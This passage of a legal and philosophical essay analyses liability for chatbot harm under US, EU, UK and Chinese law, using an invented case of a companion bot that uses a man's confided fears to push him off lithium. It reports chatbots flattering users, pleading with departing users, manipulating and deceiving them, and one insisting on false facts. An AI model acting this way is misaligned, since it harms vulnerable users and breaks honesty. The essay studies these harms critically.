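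California's SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The company must remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct. A fourteen-year-old who used an app for seven hours a day for 30 days without receiving any reminders would have missed 60 reminders. The statutory damages would be $60,000 if each missed reminder counted as a violation, or $1,000 if the missing feature counted as one violation. The family would still have to show that the violation caused the child's injury.

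California's SB 243 also imposes only a narrow duty concerning suicide. A company must maintain a protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services. If the protocol is sound and the company follows it, the company may have complied even if its chatbot produces such content in one conversation. A user's family could then sue for negligence instead, because SB 243 leaves other legal duties in place.

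Peart and colleagues criticise the New York and California laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Distress that emerges gradually and indirectly, which most models in their tests handled badly, can fall outside both laws. Much of what happened in the invented case can also fall outside them, because the man said he was worried about his kidneys and never said he wanted to hurt himself.

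Some states regulate what a chatbot may claim to be. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. This law could help a user who trusted a chatbot posing as a therapist, but a chatbot that plays an adoring girlfriend and gives bad advice about lithium is not clearly offering therapy.

Unlike all of these laws, California's AB 316 covers any AI system, including a general assistant, and imposes no duty to warn, monitor or remind anyone. It bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

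### Whether these laws cover manipulation and general assistants

Neither New York's nor California's companion law defines manipulation or prohibits it in general. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against chatbots giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or prioritize validating a child's beliefs over the facts or the child's safety. The language about validation is close to a legal definition of harmful sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors using such products.

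Washington has gone furthest, with a 2026 law that requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a companion chatbot or prolong one. Examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, encouragement to withdraw from family or friends, and pretended loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. These match several tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. But the teaser that worked best in their experiment expresses no distress, so a company could argue that the law allows it.

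Defining manipulation by listing techniques gives companies clear instructions, and courts do not have to decide what bypasses a person's judgement. But a model can produce a technique that is not on the list. Washington's protection also covers only people under eighteen, so it would not help the man in the hypothetical case. A family that sued under the state's consumer protection statute could recover for lost money or property but not for personal injury, so they would still have to rely on tort law for a death.

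State laws differ on whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT is a "companion". California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations, but excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT remembers users and talks to many of them about their troubles, so it probably meets this definition regardless of what OpenAI calls it.

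OpenAI has a better argument in New York, where a system counts as a companion only if it is designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and the law excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. But Florida's complaint describes advertisements that present ChatGPT as a source of self-care plans and help with managing health. New York could use those advertisements to show that the company markets ChatGPT for more than work. No court is known to have decided the question in either state.

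A test based on what the product does with a particular user would be better than one based on how the company describes it. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, but that original purpose hardly mattered by the time its replies were comparing it with his brother.

### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious federal proposal on liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products and so settle, for federal claims, the dispute that has occupied judges since Garcia's suit. A developer would be liable for:

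- failing to take reasonable care in design, where a reasonable alternative design was available
- failing to give adequate instructions or warnings
- breaking an express promise about the product
- supplying a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

A deployer would face a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. In the invented case, the app company added a memory of the man's fears and tools for creating characters, which looks like a substantial modification. A shop that put an unmodified chatbot on its website would usually avoid a developer's liability, though it could still have to honour what the chatbot told customers, as Air Canada had to.

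The bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress and a distortion of someone's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. No existing American chatbot statute comes closer to making manipulation itself a compensable injury. But a plaintiff would still have to prove that a defect or a failure of care distorted the behaviour. The bill would let the federal government, the states and injured people sue, and would stop developers from using contracts to waive users' rights. States could keep stronger protections.

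Other bills concentrate on children. The GUARD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification for chatbot users generally. It would also fine companies up to $100,000 if they knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage suicide or solicit sexual conduct from minors. Recklessness is easier to prove than the intent needed to convict OpenAI as a principal in Florida. The CHAT Act would require parental consent for a minor to use a companion chatbot and require companies to tell parents about conversations that involve suicidal thoughts. None of these bills is known to have become law by early December 2026.

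### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could override much of this state activity. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to revive it later that year also failed.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, some states could also lose certain federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would leave state child safety laws in place, but that exception does not bind the task force.

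The White House proposal, published in March 2026, would preserve general laws that protect children and consumers but bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Such a rule would threaten claims over the Florida shooting more than claims over a user's suicide. It might not affect private negligence suits at all, depending on how Congress worded it. The Supreme Court has sometimes read a federal ban on state "requirements" to include the duties that courts impose in tort cases, so a ban that used that word could also block families' negligence claims.

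Congress is not known to have passed a law overriding state AI laws. Axios wrote in September 2026 that the federal government had declined to enact its own guardrails, which is the main practical argument against removing the states' guardrails.

### Objections on free speech and innovation

Critics first object that the state laws regulate speech. This objection is weak against a required notice that a chatbot is not human, because the Supreme Court generally lets governments require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. It is stronger against Washington's rules on praise and pretended loneliness. A regulator has to read what the chatbot wrote to know whether the company broke those rules, and courts usually apply the strictest test to laws that depend on the content of speech. Washington can reply that it is protecting children from a commercial technique. But in 2011 the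 Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and it did not accept that interactive material needed a separate rule.

Age verification burdens adults too, since everyone has to prove their age. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring it for pornographic websites, which minors have no right to visit. But minors have a right to receive most other speech, so the GUARD Act would be harder to defend, particularly where it requires verification for an assistant people use for homework and tax questions.

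One objection to these laws is that their cost and inconsistency hinder innovation. A small company may struggle to follow different states' definitions of a companion and timetables for reminders, while OpenAI can hire lawyers to do it. Strict rules may also lead companies to exclude teenagers, including some who have nobody else to talk to. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under eighteen in November 2025, after lawsuits and public criticism. Whether that was a loss depends on the teenager, and there is little evidence on how many turned to a person or to another app instead.

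The present laws impose little burden. A reminder every three hours costs a company almost nothing, and a company that serves distressed people ought to have a suicide protocol anyway. The laws' greater weakness is that they may achieve little. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI did not reduce the effect of its flattery, and most users of companion apps already know that they are talking to software. Rules on how chatbots praise users, respond to goodbyes and use stored information about users' fears would address the problem more directly, but courts are also most likely to strike down those rules.

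## Liability in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Unlike any American state, the European Union has a general ban on harmful manipulation by AI systems, covering adults as well as children. The ban is part of the AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly in all 27 member states, and it has applied since February 2025. Regulators enforce it with fines, none of which go to injured users. Those users must seek compensation under other laws, chiefly a new directive on defective products that applies from 9 December 2026.

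### The ban on manipulation, term by term

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids companies to market, supply or use an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A regulator has to establish all of these points. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain how the Commission interprets each term, but they do not bind the courts.

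The ban can apply to several companies at once. The Act calls a firm a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The app company in the invented case is therefore probably a provider. The model firm is also a provider if its product counts as a complete AI system rather than just a model. The Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to forbid manipulative uses in its contracts. The stranger who wrote the adoring character as a hobby has no duties as a user of the system, because the Act exempts purely personal activity.

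Text chatbots are unlikely to use subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques are more relevant. The Commission describes these as designed or objectively aiming to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often through a bias or weakness. One of its examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them. The chatbot's remark to the man about courage fits this example well because it drew on a fear he had confided.

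The Commission says the ban covers a system that learned manipulative behaviour from its training data, or because people rated such behaviour highly during training, even if nobody at the company wanted this. The word "purposefully" in the ban suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate, but the article's history supports the Commission's reading. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that later changes broadened the scope.

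A company still has a reasonable counterargument, because lawmakers kept the word "purposefully" and the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly. The Commission also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate precautions against likely harm. In practice, a regulator would spend much of its time deciding whether the company had been careful, as an American jury does in a negligence case.

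**Deception.** The Commission largely excludes a model's accidental false statements from the ban, provided the company has told users about the model's limits and built in safeguards. This exception does not cover systems intended for or used in sensitive areas such as health. The companion company would say that it sells companionship, not medical advice, so the false statement about lithium might escape the ban on its own. But the statement was accompanied by manipulation, and the Commission regards the combination as more dangerous because someone under emotional pressure is less likely to question what he is told.

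To decide whether a chatbot has distorted someone's behaviour, regulators normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react, a test the European Commission takes from consumer law. When the manipulation is personalised, the Commission allows regulators to consider the particular person instead. With companion chatbots, the average-member test could miss serious harm, such as a user with bipolar disorder stopping lithium, because an average user would not be taking the drug.

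To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible it is and how vulnerable the person was. It accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly. Being hospitalised with mania should easily qualify. A human-like companion does not cause significant harm if it only makes people more engaged, but it may if it makes them dependent and puts them at risk of suicide.

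Companion apps that plead with departing users fall somewhere between these examples. De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, but more often in long conversations. The heaviest users would therefore see these pleas most often. That helps a regulator argue that the harm accumulates, but the regulator would still need evidence of dependence or illness, not just of extra time spent on the app.

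The Commission's closest example to the invented case is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban applies even without intent if the provider took no suitable precautions and users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack.

### Exploiting a vulnerability

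Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired.

The man's bipolar disorder probably counts as a disability, because the Act's definition includes long-term mental impairments. His loneliness would not count, because the Commission says anyone can be lonely. Exploiting it may still break the first ban, however. Children qualify because of their age. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in a child, which resembles what Megan Garcia alleged about Character.AI.

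Both bans apply even when the person harmed is not the chatbot's user. A European regulator could therefore act on a killing like that of Suzanne Adams, who never used the chatbot that allegedly reinforced her son's delusions.

### Large fines but no compensation

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million, while a small app company with a turnover of €20 million could owe up to €1.4 million. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. No fine under Article 5 was publicly known by early December 2026.

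The article works like a product safety rule, so it does not compensate victims. It is meant to keep dangerous systems away from people, and a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The European Commission says the article leaves liability for harm to other EU and national laws.

A breach of Article 5 could still help a victim who sues under those laws. German law, for example, lets people claim damages from someone who carelessly breaks a statute meant to protect individuals, and Article 5 appears to be such a statute. The new directive on defective products may also help, because it requires courts to presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. No court is known to have decided whether Article 5 is such a requirement.

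### The new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024), replaces one from 1985 and, like its predecessor, imposes strict liability. Each member state has to transpose the directive, which means passing its own law to achieve what the directive requires.

The new directive makes clear that software is a product. This applies whether the software is on the user's phone, in the cloud or available as an online service, according to the recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law. European claimants can therefore avoid most of the dispute over products and services that has occupied American judges.

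The directive also covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Mania, psychosis and severe depression should qualify if a doctor diagnoses them, but ordinary distress does not. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that member states still decide whether to compensate pain and suffering and how much to award.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and any ability it has to learn after release. Two recitals are especially useful against chatbot companies. One says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, which weakens the argument that nobody could have predicted a particular reply. The other says that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective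 product safe.

Claimants also get more help with evidence than European courts have traditionally given. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) explains that once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests or conversation logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Reed Smith warns companies that disclosure could expose advice from their in-house lawyers, because many member states do not treat it as confidential in court.

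The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a relevant safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. For technically complex products, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

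In most EU member states, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Finland will not allow this defence. Elsewhere, a chatbot company would have trouble using it for sycophancy, because OpenAI described the problem publicly in May 2025.

### Whether bad advice can be a defect

The biggest uncertainty for chatbot users is whether the directive covers a chatbot's replies. The recital that classes software as a product excludes information, so the directive does not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. A chatbot company can argue that its replies are also information.

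It can support this with *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper's column on natural remedies recommended putting grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher for €4,400. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its accuracy was unrelated to the inherent characteristics of a printed newspaper.

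The false statement about lithium is much like the horseradish column, because it is wrong health advice that somebody followed and would have been just as wrong in print. If a user gets one wrong answer to one question from a general assistant, *Krone* may well defeat a product liability claim.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A chatbot's software composes every reply, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink have no effect on what a columnist writes. The Court also relied on the 1985 directive not covering services, but the new directive expressly covers software supplied as a service. The new directive also treats some flows of information as components of a product, and its recitals give the example of the live traffic data that a navigation system needs.

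The man in the invented case should therefore base his claim on the manipulation rather than the false sentence. He would argue that the app was built to store users' fears, agree with their doubts and use their affection, and that it did so in many conversations. Those are characteristics of the software itself, like sharp edges on a toy, and would be dangerous even if every medical fact in the replies were correct. This is the better reading of the directive, because otherwise the exception for information would exclude most harm by chatbots from a law written with AI systems in mind. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

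### Which countries have transposed the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith reported in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Slovakia has since passed its law, according to Wolf Theiss. In Germany, Hausding (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the law passed that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) tells German consumers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December.

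In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had published drafts or bills but not adopted them. During the summer, Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, and France had only a working group.

The delay matters because a directive does not by itself give anyone a claim against a private company. If a state is late, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. A user who still loses out may be able to claim compensation from the state. Some governments plan to backdate their laws. The Bulgarian draft would apply to products released from 9 December even if parliament adopts it later.

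The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary still gives the date as after 9 December, repeating an error in the original text that the EU has since corrected. A chatbot released in 2025 stays under the old directive, which does not clearly cover software. But if the company substantially modifies the chatbot through an update, the modified version counts as newly released. Replacing the underlying model might well be a substantial modification, but a small correction would not be. Since companies replace their models often, the old rules should matter less each year.

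### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue because a company was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output or its failure to produce one, but the claimant would still have had to prove the fault.

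In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Member states and industry had questioned whether the proposal was needed alongside the Product Liability Directive, and the Commission had begun to promote simpler digital rules. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty that benefited large technology companies.

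The Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, but not for a ruined reputation or for savings lost on a chatbot's bad advice. Someone like Robby Starbuck or Jake Moffatt would have to rely on national law, and the burden of proof varies by country. German courts have required manufacturers in many product cases since 1968 to prove they were not careless, but a claimant elsewhere may have to prove the company was careless without seeing its files.

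Two other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices, including taking advantage of a misfortune that impairs a consumer's judgement. Since 2022 it has required member states to give consumers individual remedies, including compensation. Unlike Article 5, it does not require significant harm, so it suits a user whom a chatbot manipulated into renewing a subscription. It is less useful to the man in the invented case because it concerns commercial decisions, and deciding to stop taking lithium is not obviously one.

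Data protection law may help him more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company usually needs explicit consent to use information about someone's health, and a person can claim compensation for a breach, including for distress. The man's fears about lithium are health data. If the app stored and used them without valid consent, he could claim for the breach even if he could not prove that the messages made him ill.

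Italy's data protection authority used the same regulation against Replika, a companion app. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the app, to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information, and had no working age check although it claimed to exclude minors. The fine is one of the few penalties so far against a companion chatbot company, but it was for Luka's handling of data, not the app's emotional influence on users.

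The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, meant to address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act had not become law by early December, and Parliament and the member states usually need more than a year to agree on a proposal of this size. In November 2025 Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without a parent's consent.

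### The invented case in Germany

Suppose the man lives in Germany and the companion app came out there in January 2027. He could complain to the regulator under Article 5 and sue both companies under the German law that transposes the directive. The table compares this suit with one in California.

| Question | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Disputed | Yes, as software |
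| Is wrong advice alone a defect? | Doubtful, and free speech may be a defence | Doubtful because of *Krone* |
| Who must prove a defective design? | The company must justify the design once he shows that it injured him | He must, but presumptions may help |
| Can he get internal documents? | Yes, through broad discovery | Yes, by court order if his claim is plausible |
| What if the app company cannot pay? | In negligence, the model firm owes all the economic loss but only its share of the rest | The model firm owes everything if its model was a defective component |
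| Are punitive damages possible? | Yes | No |

The presumptions help a plaintiff more in Germany than they would in California, because the standard of proof is higher. A German judge must normally be firmly convinced that the plaintiff's account is true. If the man proves that the app tended to turn users against their medication, the judge should presume that this defect caused his relapse, because a relapse is a typical result of such a defect. The company would then have to disprove this, perhaps with pharmacy records showing that he had stopped lithium before the chatbot mentioned it. He would not have to prove what he would have done without the messages, which is the weakest part of his American case.

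He would find it harder to hold the model firm liable. A component's manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The firm would blame the app's memory feature and the character's instructions, just as it would in California. That defence should fail if the evidence showed that the model flattered users in every app that used it.

The companies would also have weaker free-speech defences. European courts protect freedom of expression but weigh it against other interests, such as health. The EU's nearest equivalent to Section 230 protects services that store information provided by their users. It might cover the instructions the stranger wrote for the character, but it does not seem to cover replies the company's own system generates.

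Overall, he is more likely to win in Germany but would probably receive much less, because German judges award far smaller sums for suffering than American juries do. His health insurer would normally pay the hospital and then claim that money from the companies. If he lost, he would have to pay the other side's legal costs, up to the amounts set by a statutory scale, which discourages uncertain claims. This may be one reason the well-known suits over chatbots and suicide have been American, even though Europeans use the same products.

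### The United Kingdom

The EU's new directive does not apply in Great Britain. People injured there can sue for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's old directive and does not clearly cover software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing the Act.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material, including content that encourages suicide. Its regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Like Article 5 of the AI Act, it does not give injured users a claim for damages.

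Lawmakers designed the Act mainly for search engines and services where people see each other's posts. Ofcom has said the Act also covers chatbots that users create and share with others, so an app that hosts user-made characters can fall within it. General-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions, according to Peart and colleagues. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

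Oddly, the Act can apply to the adoring character in the invented case because another user wrote it, but might not apply if the company had written it. A chatbot intended to diagnose or treat an illness may also need approval as a medical device, but a companion that only happens to talk about lithium probably does not.

### China

China regulates companion chatbots more directly than the EU or Britain. In April 2026, its internet regulator and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction.

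Companies must not encourage emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. They must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and respond when someone appears to be at risk of suicide. They may not offer children virtual romantic partners. The ban on manipulation protects adults as well as children, and it would cover the man's messages about lithium more clearly than any American statute does.

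Regulators enforce the measures, so a user who wants compensation has to sue under China's Civil Code. In a case reported in January 2026, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

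The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim. It held that a chatbot is not a legal person and could not make a promise on the company's behalf. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove the company was at fault. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and Liang had not shown that the false information caused him any loss. The court did not have to consider manipulation. A user harmed by a companion chatbot could now cite the specific duties in the 2026 measures, and a company that had ignored them would find it much harder to show it had taken reasonable care.

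## Responsibility for manipulation that nobody intended

Most people think of manipulation as deliberate. In the invented case, a stranger wrote an adoring character for fun, the app company added a memory feature, and the model firm trained its model to write replies that people liked. None of them decided to use a man's private fears to get him to stop taking lithium. So either nobody manipulated him, or manipulation can happen without anyone intending it.

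Legislators who want to ban manipulation and engineers who want to test for it have to decide whether it requires intent. A court can often avoid this question, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on how manipulation is defined. The EU's ban shows the difficulty, since its text includes the word "purposefully" but the Commission applies the ban to systems that learned to manipulate by themselves.

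### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

In one of the most influential accounts, published in 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, which the person is unaware of and could not easily discover. It usually exploits a weakness in how the person decides, and it is more worrying when it targets one individual's weaknesses. Suppose your friends know you worry about your weight. They hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober and are better off, but on this account they have manipulated you. If they had openly waved martinis at you, they would have tempted you but not manipulated you.

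A companion chatbot with memory fits much of this description. It stores its user's weaknesses, and the user cannot see the instructions or training behind its replies. But Susser and his co-authors count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. If nobody at either firm meant to conceal anything, then by their definition the chatbot did not manipulate the man.

They leave a partial way around this. Because it is hard to prove that manipulation succeeded, they focus on "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This is close to a negligence standard, so it might cover a firm that kept training its model on user approval after reading OpenAI's 2025 account of the results. However, the word "strategy" still suggests that somebody chose to influence people this way.

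Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She may see what he is doing and still cancel the trip. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. That requirement makes the wrong depend on how alert the victim is and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

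This disagreement matters for chatbots. A character that pleads with a departing user does so openly, so it might not count as manipulation on the first account, but it could on Klenk's. A notice explaining how the app keeps people talking would partly remedy hidden influence, but would do much less about the kind Klenk describes.

Klenk holds that someone manipulates you if they want you to do, think or feel something and choose their method without caring whether it shows you any reasons to do so. This definition requires someone with an aim. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces the aim with a function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designers intended. YouTube's recommendation system picks the next video to hold the viewer's attention, without checking whether the viewer has a reason to watch it.

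Training a chatbot on approval similarly strengthens whatever replies people like. It will strengthen a good argument for staying on lithium if people like hearing it, but it will strengthen a flattering remark about courage more if they prefer that.

The weakness of Klenk's account is its breadth. He accepts that it covers much ordinary selling, and parents who get small children to do things without explaining why. He replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That is a reasonable philosophical answer, but it means a legislature could not simply ban manipulation in his sense. He also recognises that his account risks counting every generative AI system as manipulative. Real training is more mixed, however, since the signals OpenAI uses may include accuracy as well as approval.

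Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one somebody would have chosen if they had wanted to give reasons. An engineer could try this on a chatbot by instructing a second copy to give users the best reasons it can, sending both copies the same messages and comparing the replies. When the man mentioned his prescription, the second copy might have suggested a blood test. The comparison would be useful evidence, but somebody would still have to decide which reasons were good.

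Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* for holding AI to stricter standards than people, and judges a reply by its effect on the user, whether or not anyone intended it. Roughly, a reply is manipulative if it leads someone away from the choice they would endorse with better information and time to think. The man would probably have stayed on lithium if he had known the truth about relapse and had a week to think it over. Applying this test requires knowing what he would have chosen, which is also the hardest thing for him to prove in an American court. The test also doesn't count a chatbot as manipulative if it plays on someone's fears to push them towards a choice they would have endorsed anyway.

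Researchers who test models have not settled on a definition either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. It cites both Susser and Klenk, although Klenk's view does not require manipulation to be deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone, without their full awareness, to achieve a goal. Yet its examples of harm include dependence on products that developers have optimised for engagement, and many users know that these products are designed to keep them using them.

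Klenk's later account seems the most useful for designers and regulators because it focuses on what a company built its system to achieve, which the company can change. Intention still matters for blame. A manager who keeps a feature after learning that it works by making lonely people feel guilty has behaved worse than one who never thought to check.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody intended the manipulation, it may seem that nobody is responsible for it. Andreas Matthias named this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, whether the maker or the user is responsible depends on the instructions. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but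 if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode.

Matthias argued that machines which learn while they operate upset this arrangement. He imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would. He thought nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible, so society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

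The argument fits current chatbots less well than it fits the robot dog. A language model does not normally retrain itself during a conversation. The company trains a version, tests it, releases it and can withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025. The memory feature changes the model's input, but the company designed that feature too. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without proper warnings. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, because a company that cannot predict its individual replies can still decide whether to sell it.

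Companies also choose what a model learns to achieve. The imaginary dog galloped because its makers rewarded longer battery life and gave too little weight to collisions. No engineer wrote the line about the man's courage, but engineers decided how heavily to reward replies that people liked. Executives then released the model, and their companies earned money from it. It seems fair that those who profit from such a risk should pay for the harm that results.

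This reply is a good argument for making firms pay damages, but not for condemning them. Engineers adopted human feedback largely to make models more helpful, and in 2021 they could reasonably have believed that people would prefer honest answers. That belief became much harder to defend once companies had evidence of sycophancy. The reply also leaves open how to divide the damages when one firm chose the training target and another built the app.

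In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues defend a similar conclusion by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. They see talking to a companion chatbot as make-believe, in which people can be deeply moved by a character they know is not real. Goethe's 1774 novel about a young man's suicide was linked to real suicides, but Goethe could not watch his readers or revise their copies. Game companies can monitor players and issue updates. Chatbot companies can do more, following conversations as they happen and changing the product at any time. They can foresee the kinds of harm users may suffer, though not which users will suffer it.

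Voinea and colleagues add that companies design chatbots so that the fiction carries over into real life, with message windows like those people use for their friends and characters that say they missed the user. They presume that companies do this deliberately because it is profitable, but offer no evidence from inside the companies. Their argument doesn't need this presumption, because foresight and continuing control are enough for responsibility. The make-believe theory is also less convincing for the users who matter most here, because a man who believes what a chatbot tells him about lithium or spies is no longer pretending.

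Some philosophers reject the idea that responsibility requires control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, describes several arguments for this view. One is that strict liability already makes people pay for outcomes they could not control, and another is that engineers accept responsibility for risky products as part of their profession. Johnson thinks the idea of a responsibility gap rests on a misunderstanding of how technology develops.

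However, compensation closes only part of the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps, over who is to blame, who can explain what happened, who answers to the public, and who feels obliged to prevent the next harm. A settlement with secret terms, like the one in Megan Garcia's case, may compensate a family but do little about any of these.

Users may also be blamed for the harm. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) applies Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as part of a car absorbs a crash. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users of AI companions describe something like this. One noticed that a chatbot tried to stop him "less and less" as he went on, and doubted that its developers could be unaware of it. He was generalizing from his own experience,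 but a company could easily check whether its chatbot behaves this way by testing long conversations.

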